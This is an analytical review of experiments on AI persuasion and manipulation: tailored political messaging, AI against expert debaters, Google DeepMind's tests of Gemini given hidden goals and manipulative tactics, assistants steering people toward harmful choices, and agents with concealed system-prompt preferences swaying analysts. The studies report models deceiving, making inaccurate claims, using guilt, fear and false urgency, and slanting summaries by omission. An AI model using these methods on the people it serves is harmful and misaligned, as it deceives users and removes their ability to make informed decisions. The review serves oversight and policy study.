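*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 people on how teachers' own views should figure in the classroom. GPT-4 gave each person one of four treatments: a single general message, a single message tailored to their survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out people's own reasons for changing their mind. All four moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the general message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences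 of two points or more.

Argyle and colleagues also checked what the tailoring had changed. They converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. The full texts of general and tailored messages formed separate clusters, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped, so GPT-4 had reworded the same case for each reader. The experiment aimed to vary the delivery and hold the argument constant, so the result is weak evidence about a persuader who picks a different argument for each person. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and plain debates, and they suspect that the personal details instead changed which issues it raised.

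*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. In the simplest form of tailoring, the model's instructions included the participant's starting opinion and the reasons they had written for it. The team also trained models on conversations that included those reasons and nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party, and used the same data to choose between candidate replies.

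Tailoring increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of that. With this many participants, the effect is almost certainly real but small.

The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds beyond the conversation itself. Every model could read what the person typed, whether or not it had a profile. People who argue about immigration soon reveal what worries them about it, and a competent model will respond to that. Hackenburg and Margetts, using thinner data, found no gain from a profile in one-off messages, even though a profile should add more when the writer gets no reply.

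### What moved opinions instead

Using facts made models more persuasive than using profiles of their listeners did. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to argue, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a bare request to be persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the bare request. Appeals to moral values, the approach most like tailoring, did worse than the bare request. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

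Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to teach a model to predict, partway through an exchange, how much a reply would shift the person's view. They then had the persuading model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points for openly available models and much less for commercial ones. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. This method adapts to the person, because the prediction depends on everything they have said so far, but it requires no information about them from before the conversation.

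These gains came with a loss of accuracy. The team checked 466,769 claims, mostly using a model with web search whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to rely on information and 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

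The falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. For someone who has to approve a launch, the more practical finding is that these models are most convincing and least reliable when they make long, well-referenced arguments.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

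Crowd workers and single messages are easy comparisons for a model, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version adds a follow-up survey from September. In the first three experiments, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the control condition, participants chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic.

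| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, beyond the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

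The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower. The debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had sent 294 words almost at once. With a limit of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

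Tailoring seems to have contributed little to the AI's lead over the human persuaders. The models were told to provide information, and the researchers attribute their lead to how much they provided. The human persuaders could adapt to their partners, and they reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The AI's lead was also significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the team examined, as one would expect if the same approach worked on nearly everyone.

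In a fourth experiment, either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a real £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised about 7p more per person than the control, and the AI about 21p more. Here too the model's instructions were about facts, in this case what a donation achieves.

When the team surveyed people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation decision was also undetectable. This fading matters less when an official acts within an hour of reading a memo than when a campaign wants votes next year.

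Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

### Why the results differ

The AI's lead over expert persuaders fits poorly with a summary of the research from six months earlier. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people (a pooled gap of 0.02 standard deviations). But the average hides real differences between the results, because chance explains only about a quarter of their variation.

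Three factors together explained most of that variation: the type of model, the subject, and whether people read one message or had a conversation. With only 12 results, though, a few factors can easily fit well by luck. The models were also old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Only one of the 12 results, from Salvi and colleagues, involved personalisation, so the pooled figure is almost no evidence about tailoring. Much of the disagreement about whether AI out-persuades people comes from comparing different models and formats.

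Studies also differ in what the model knows about the person, and demographic facts may be the least useful kind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game to test "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. A target chooses between three proposals, for example on AI policy, each of which affects three things the target may care about. The target knows five of these nine effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal.

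The designers built the game so that a fully informed target would not make the choice the persuader wants. A target who learned only two of the missing facts would make that choice, so the persuader wins by revealing those two and withholding the rest. The launch summaries in the invented example of the two test-report readers also left out the fact that would have changed the decision.

Persuaders could see what the target knew and valued in some rounds and had to ask in others. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 did very well if it could see this information and no better than chance if it had to ask, while human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the targets were people, o3 beat the human persuaders, and clearly so when it could see what the target knew and valued. With these targets, rhetoric made up for some of o3's weakness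 at getting information by asking. Newer models may ask better questions.

The largest gain from a profile comes from an experiment with simulated people. In Han, Du and colleagues' *Ψ-Bench* (2026), ten models tried to change the mind of a "client" played by another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, which worked from a written profile that included personality and manner of speaking. Letting the persuader read the profile first raised its persuasion score by 18.24% on average, while inaccurate profiles made little difference.

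But the simulated client's responses were based on the profile, so a persuader that reads it sees something close to the client's instructions. Real people don't act from a one-page description. DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the conversations. The team compared simulated clients with the people they were based on, in 50 conversations with five volunteers, and the persuasion scores correlated at about 0.45. That is enough to rank models roughly, but not to estimate how much a profile would help persuade a real person.

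A model can also adapt to a person's state from minute to minute. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received measures of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adjust its tone. Participants learned of this only halfway through the session, and before then they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adaptive one on a seven-point scale. Over the whole session, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without.

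The difference is striking, but the sample is tiny, and the model received extra instructions as well as extra data. With sensing on, its replies contained fewer questions, so it may have been more persuasive because it was more assertive. Giving the model someone else's heartbeat data and checking whether the advantage remained would settle whether the personal data mattered. Hackenburg and Margetts made a similar comparison using false profiles, but Wei and colleagues did not. After the disclosure, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that people's opinions became harder to move. Since the disclosure always came at the midpoint, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

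The length of the messages may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In both the trial by Salvi and colleagues and the headset study, the model could write no more than two sentences at a time. Knowing the person might help a model choose well when it has room for only one argument, but a model that makes 37 claims in a conversation doesn't need to choose, because one of them is likely to suit the listener anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of several reasons why the number of claims might matter so much. If so, making many claims can substitute for knowing the person, and tailoring should matter most in short messages. Nobody has tested this directly, and the short charity posts in Caffier and colleagues' experiments gained little from tailoring. If it does hold, tailoring would be a particular concern for executives, who mostly read short summaries.

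### The Reddit experiment

In 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been testing AI persuasion on its users without their knowledge or consent. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and anyone whose mind changes can award the successful reply a mark called a delta. The researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. For some of the comments, a model first guessed personal details about the person who had posted the opinion from their posting history. The moderators complained to the university, and after an outcry the researchers said they would not publish their results.

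The experiment came closer than any of the trials above to how someone would tailor a message to a particular person. The opinions were people's own, nobody paid them to read the replies, and the profiles came from what they had written in public rather than from a survey. For the same reasons, it was a serious breach of trust. Without a peer-reviewed paper, it can't establish how much the profiles helped, and figures from the unpublished draft should not count as evidence either way.

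### From thousands of strangers to one official

The published trials on people all report average effects, which can hide differences between individuals. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring moves everybody by 0.43 points, or that it moves one person in 20 by 8.6 points and the others not at all. Researchers can't easily tell these apart, because nobody can have the same first conversation twice, once with a model that knows them and once with a model that doesn't. They can compare groups, and those comparisons mostly show similar effects. The only difference Hackenburg and Margetts found was that people aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did. But a persuader who studies a particular official is looking for what sets her apart as an individual, which group comparisons don't measure.

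Suppose these averages applied to her, and an outsider thinks she is equally likely to lean for or against a proposal. The outsider's guess about her support, on a scale from 0 to 100, might follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 25. If she approves whenever her support is above 50, a push of 0.43 points raises the chance of approval from 50% to 50.7%. A push of 10.6 points, the effect of the information-heavy conversations in 2025, raises it to about 66%. Under these assumptions, getting her into a conversation at all matters much more to the persuader than her profile does.

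A profile of her would probably help an assistant persuade her more than the trials imply. What it could learn from her correspondence, such as which figures she never checks, is more like the information o3 exploited in Moore and colleagues' game than like her age and party. The finding that nine attributes were no better than one doesn't count against this, since all nine were the same sort of fact.

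Her decision also differs from a political opinion. Most people have already heard the main arguments about immigration, but a person deciding whether to launch a product often depends on others for the facts. A persuader therefore gains more power by choosing which facts she sees than by doing the same with a voter.

Participants had agreed to a conversation and, in the expert comparison, spent a median of 14 minutes on it. A minister is unlikely to give a stranger's chatbot that long, which would also protect her. Knowing the subject seems to help a little too. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. These figures compare the AI with other persuaders and don't measure how far well-informed people move.

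Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants had never met the persuaders. Messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, so the AI's lead might not hold against a trusted friend or doctor. Familiarity could also make an AI more persuasive. A decision-maker who has relied on an assistant's summaries for a year may scrutinize the next one less than she would a canvasser's message. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations make the effects last or add up, and most people in their follow-up had gone months without another conversation.

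## Google DeepMind's manipulation experiment and the limits developers set

The debate and political trials measured how much a model changed people's opinions. They did not measure whether it used fair means, and they mostly did not measure whether people acted on their new opinions. Google DeepMind tried to measure both for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. Its safety rules set how manipulative a model can be before it needs extra safeguards, so the company wanted a test it could repeat on later models.

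### Three choices and a set of one-sided cards

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. In public policy, they considered a proposal from their own country, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one that could gain or lose 25% or more in a year. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy the next morning and a gentler one that takes at least an hour. The researchers invented the funds and supplements so that nobody would already have an opinion about them.

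About a third of the participants learned about the subject from six cards. The cards seemed to come from web searches, financial analysts or a focus group, but the researchers had chosen them to favour one side.

The other participants chatted with Gemini for at least five turns each way. The researchers had given it a hidden goal, such as moving people towards the risky fund. In one version they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other they did not ask for manipulation, and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The second version represents an innocent-looking instruction that only states a goal, like one a company might give a sales assistant. Because the cards were one-sided too, the experiment measures Gemini's advantage over biased reading material rather than over balanced advice.

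The researchers counted participants who started out against the goal as switching sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Participants who already leaned towards the goal counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to 100, for example from 60 to 80.

After the conversations, participants could make commitments. On policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 on their chosen investments. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. None of these organisations or products existed, but participants learned this only afterwards, so they believed real money was at stake when they chose.

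### Which conversations changed minds

The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues publish. The figures for switching sides cover only people who started out against the goal.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
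| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini did best in finance, where it also got more people to stake their bonus, though this shows only that they were confident in their final plan, whichever fund it favoured. In public policy, it beat the cards on both measures of belief and on petition signatures, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, it beat the cards only at making people switch, and only when instructed to manipulate.

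Among participants who already leaned towards the goal, the odds of strengthening a view were 4.76 times as high after a finance conversation with Gemini as after the finance cards, mainly because the cards had so little effect. The finance cards strengthened the view of only 17% of these participants, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the health cards. When Gemini used tactics, it strengthened the view of 49% in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health.

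In health, participants found Gemini repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers suggest that its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in the high-stakes settings where people will use it. Approving a product launch, like the finance task, depends on unfamiliar figures that a model can offer to explain, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the results would be similar.

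### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The researchers separate a model's propensity, how often it tries to manipulate, from its efficacy, how often people change their minds or commit to something. To measure propensity, they had a second language model check every Gemini response in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an outside group, casting doubt on people's sources of information, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The second model marked at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the hidden goal.

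These rates are per response, so a person is more likely to encounter a tactic in a longer conversation. If tactics appeared independently, five responses would include at least one about 37% of the time at the lower rate and about 84% at the higher one. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but this made almost no difference in the policy conversations. The donation rates were 14.7% with the instructions and 14.6% without, and none of the policy differences was statistically significant. Across all three subjects, the instructions made a significant difference on only three of 12 measures: strengthening views in finance, and strengthening and switching views in health.

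Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company found no evidence that it was better at changing minds.

The manipulative tactics probably did not cause most of the changes of mind. The researchers count any change of mind as a success, including one that follows a good argument, which is why they call the measure "persuasive efficacy". A model with a hidden goal can still argue from facts, and facts worked best in the political trials.

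Some tactics may also make people harder to persuade. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on participants' sources. But these are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt because the person is resisting. The researchers did not correct for testing many correlations, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

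It is also hard to say what counts as a tactic. On clear examples, the labelling model matched outside experts' judgement 95% of the time. On difficult cases, it matched human labellers only 57% of the time. In a small sample of these, the experts and the ordinary labellers agreed with each other no better than chance. Errors like these would make any real link between tactics and results look weaker than it is.

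Developers can measure attempts to persuade much more easily than successes, because they don't need human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts only attempts. In August 2025, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics almost every time. This kind of count shows whether a model will try to persuade when asked, but not whether anyone would believe it.

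None of the eight tactics involves leaving out information, which is a more serious gap for someone trying to protect a decision from manipulation. The two slanted launch summaries in the invented example did not appeal to guilt, fear or urgency, so the labelling model would probably not have flagged either one.

### Differences between countries

Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Indian participants differed significantly from American or British ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Americans and Britons differed from each other in 5 of 12. On health and policy questions, Indians were more likely to make commitments, both in principle and with money, but strengthened their views less often. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views and to donate.

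Akbulut and colleagues reasonably take this as a warning against assuming that results from one country hold in another. But the comparison doesn't show that Gemini manipulates people more easily in one country than in another, because it pools everyone in a country, including people who saw only the cards. The Indian participants also considered different policies and funds. A country where people sign petitions readily would stand out even if Gemini had no effect there. A better test would compare how much more Gemini influenced people than the cards did in each country.

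### Assistants with a hidden motive

An earlier trial, from February 2025, gave its control group a helpful assistant instead of cards, which makes it easier to see the effect of giving an assistant a hidden goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make either financial or emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Each person was given three imaginary scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options were products that did not exist, were excessive or would make the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional scenarios, such as dealing with a conflict, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

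Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant and rated the options again. The neutral assistant tried to help them. The manipulative assistant had a hidden incentive to steer them, and a "strategy-enhanced" assistant had the same incentive and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

People moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of the financial cases with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the strategy-enhanced one. In the emotional cases, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%, respectively. The paper's abstract gives different figures for finance, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one. But the effect size it reports (a Cohen's h of 0.68, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages) fits only 28.3% and 61.4%.

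Adding the list of strategies to the hidden incentive therefore had no detectable further effect, much as explicit instructions to manipulate added little in Google DeepMind's policy conversations. In both trials, someone who wanted to steer people needed to give the model a goal but didn't need to supply any expertise in psychology.

Most participants didn't notice the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Without being asked, 13.2% of those with the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those with the strategy-enhanced one and none of those with the neutral one. Each group had only about 40 people, so these percentages represent a small number of comments. If the difference between the first two groups is real, the textbook strategies made the manipulation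 easier to detect without making it more effective.

The strategy-enhanced assistant also changed its approach to suit the decision. It appealed to pleasure in 45.8% of its replies in the emotional scenarios, compared with 29.8% in the financial ones, where it relied more on diverting attention and justifying its advice. This kind of tailoring responds to the situation and doesn't require a profile of the person. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to harmful financial options. People with greater trust in AI showed the same tendency, but that result fell short of the usual level of statistical significance.

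The choices were hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by following bad advice. The researchers had also decided which option in each scenario was good, and real decisions are rarely so clear. Even participants who used a helpful assistant moved to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial cases.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's experiment was meant to help the company decide whether a model needs more safeguards. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for severe risks, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

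Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if extra harm "at severe scale" could reasonably be expected to result. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. If a model reached it, the company would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside Google. That judgment would be based partly on a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are good enough. A slightly lower alert threshold prompts a closer look before a model reaches the level.

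For Gemini 3 Pro's assessment, 610 people in the UK took part in an experiment on policy topics like the one Akbulut and colleagues describe. Google DeepMind judged the model mainly by how often it succeeded, not how often it tried, because the level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. Gemini 3 Pro changed minds more than the cards did on most measures but did not come near the alert threshold, so the company concluded that it had not reached the level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a newer model.

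Using Gemini to sway a single minister could in principle fall within the definition, if enough depended on the decision. But Google DeepMind describes the risk as large-scale harm. It does not recommend stronger protection against theft of a model that poses this risk, partly because it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Journalists and rival campaigns may notice a flood of slanted messages to voters, but they are unlikely to see a private exchange with one executive.

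The framework also does little to prevent influence inside a company. For manipulation, it requires the release safeguards only when a model goes to people outside Google, and the company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. But an employee could use an assistant to tailor a launch request to a particular executive without any special access.

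A separate part of the framework, on misalignment, would cover a model that slanted its advice to pursue its own aims. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists "decision sabotage" as one way such a model could cause severe harm. But the related tests measure whether a model understands its own situation and can escape oversight, not whether it can persuade anyone.

The manipulation test also does not give the model a profile of the person. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques to future work. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) writes that the next experiments will examine audio, video, images and agents. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled experiment does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

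### OpenAI's rules on persuasion

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google DeepMind's framework. The framework had reserved its highest persuasion level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, a standard that would have included ministers and executives. OpenAI continued to track biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It planned to deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

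Under that version of the framework, no persuasion result could block a release, however alarming it was. But rules for behaviour apply to every conversation, while a threshold makes little difference until a model gets close to it. OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, prohibit a model from producing content aimed at manipulating the political views of specific individuals or groups, which covers an official better than Google DeepMind's threshold does. It's less clear that this rule would stop someone from tailoring a memo to a finance director, because a view about a purchase isn't a political view.

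Models must also not steer their users towards an agenda of their own, including by omitting relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. The slanted launch summaries closely fit that description if the slant came from the model itself. However, the rule does not guarantee that models will follow it.

Other developers still test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities the company assesses, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

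### The European rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is the only one of these documents that mentions decision-makers. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

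But the code sets out what developers must assess and reduce, and gives officials no protection of their own. A developer could also meet its obligation mostly by running tests on members of the public. An experiment like Google DeepMind's provides much more evidence about large populations than about decision-makers.

Article 5 of the AI Act is binding and has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And it must cause significant harm to that person or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. Distorting one person's decision is enough, so the ban in principle covers manipulation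 of an official or executive.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it would not cover a finance director's fear of looking slow.

Suppose the executive in the invented example approved the launch after reading the assistant's summary. Leaving out the failures on dropped connections might count as a deceptive technique if somebody had designed the assistant to do it. The technique would be harder to call purposeful if the assistant had merely learned to please her. Proving a violation would also require showing that she would have refused if she had known, and that significant harm followed or was likely. Engineers restored the deleted records within an hour during testing, so a court might well find no significant harm, even though the summary kept her from making an informed decision. If the system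 held hospital records and the backups failed, the same summary might be illegal.

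## How AI agents steered professional analysts

Executives usually base decisions on a few figures and a recommendation that an analyst has prepared from test results. Many analysts now prepare these with an AI agent that writes the code and suggests methods. An agent that influences the analyst can therefore influence the executive without writing to her.

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a randomised trial of AI influence on professionals. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) is the full paper, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) is a shorter account. The trial didn't test tailoring, because a coin flip decided what each agent argued for, regardless of who was using it.

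### Four choices with no right answer

The participants were 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what caused an outcome. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data about a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advice programme for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme had raised productivity, then recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end it.

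*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices the analysts had to make, each between two methods that a competent specialist could defend. In one of them, they could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. These measures can move in opposite directions, for example if an adviser persuades a farmer to buy much more fertiliser.

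To compare farms in the programme with farms outside it, they could use "difference-in-differences", which compares how much each group improved over the same period. This goes wrong if the enrolled farms were already improving faster. Or they could compare the two groups' productivity directly and adjust for known differences such as size. This goes wrong if the groups differ in some unmeasured way, such as how ambitious the farmers are.

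Analysts also had to decide whether to estimate the effect for the enrolled farms or for the whole membership. Farms that sign up may be the ones with the most to gain, so their results may be a poor guide to a wider roll-out. But estimating the effect for all members involves guessing about farms that never took part. Finally, analysts could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

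A coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the researchers put this preference in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the agent receives and the user doesn't see. The agent had to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that their agent had a side.

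The coin flip makes it possible to tell whether the agent influenced the analysts. An analyst and a model that learned statistics from the same textbooks will often prefer the same method, so agreement alone would not show influence. When chance picks the agent's side, an analyst who ignores the agent will still agree with it about half the time, so agreement well above half can be attributed to the agent.

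### How often the analysts followed the agent

On average, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives the figure for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
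| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Farms covered | Whole membership, or enrolled farms | 81% |

Specialists in causal inference may have firmer habits about comparison methods than about how to measure a harvest, which would explain the order. But the gap between 92% and 81% is only five or six of the 50 analysts, so it could also be chance.

The 86% of analysts who chose the option the agent favoured include some who would have picked it anyway. Herdagdelen and colleagues' main estimate avoids this problem by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the other one. The difference is 72 percentage points, roughly 86% against 14%. If no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss that set the agent's side determined about 72% of the choices. In the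 other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same method whichever side the agent took, and about half of those choices matched the agent's side.

If the four choices were independent, 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all of them (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81), compared with 6% by chance. The true share is probably higher, since someone who follows an agent on one choice is likely to follow it on the next.

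Some analysts said which option they preferred before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% gives a rough idea of how often analysts would have changed their minds without any argument. After adjustment, the researchers estimated that the agent increased switching by 53 percentage points.

Having a view beforehand gave analysts some protection. The coin put the agent against a stated view about half the time, so analysts who had stated one ended up on the agent's side in about 77% of cases (the average of 60% and 94%). The figure for all choices was 86%, so analysts who had not stated a view must have followed the agent more than 86% of the time. They may have had no view to give up. According to OBOZ.UA, the researchers say that experts don't always start with a position and often form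 one while they work, when the agent is already arguing for an option.

### Why the final recommendation moved less

The agent had much less effect when it argued directly for expanding or ending the programme. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, and 36% when it did not. With about 25 analysts in each group, that is a difference of four or five people.

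The evidence that this effect is real is borderline. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the main model, which accounts for some of the participants' characteristics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Both figures are for the recommendation as a whole, which could also be to extend the programme for now. They are also one-sided, meaning they count only results in the predicted direction. That's reasonable when nobody expects an agent to push people away from its own advice, but a two-sided test would double them to about 0.07 and 0.14, both above 0.05.

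The estimated effect in the main statistical model is 17 points. The 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −5 to 39 points, so the trial's results are consistent with either a negligible or a large effect on the recommendation.

The researchers explain the smaller effect by noting that analysts already had their own estimate by this point and could compare it with the effectiveness threshold set by the task, a 3–4% rise in productivity. That left less room for argument than the choice of a method did. Agreeing on criteria in advance is also a common way to protect a safety decision, and it seems to have helped here.

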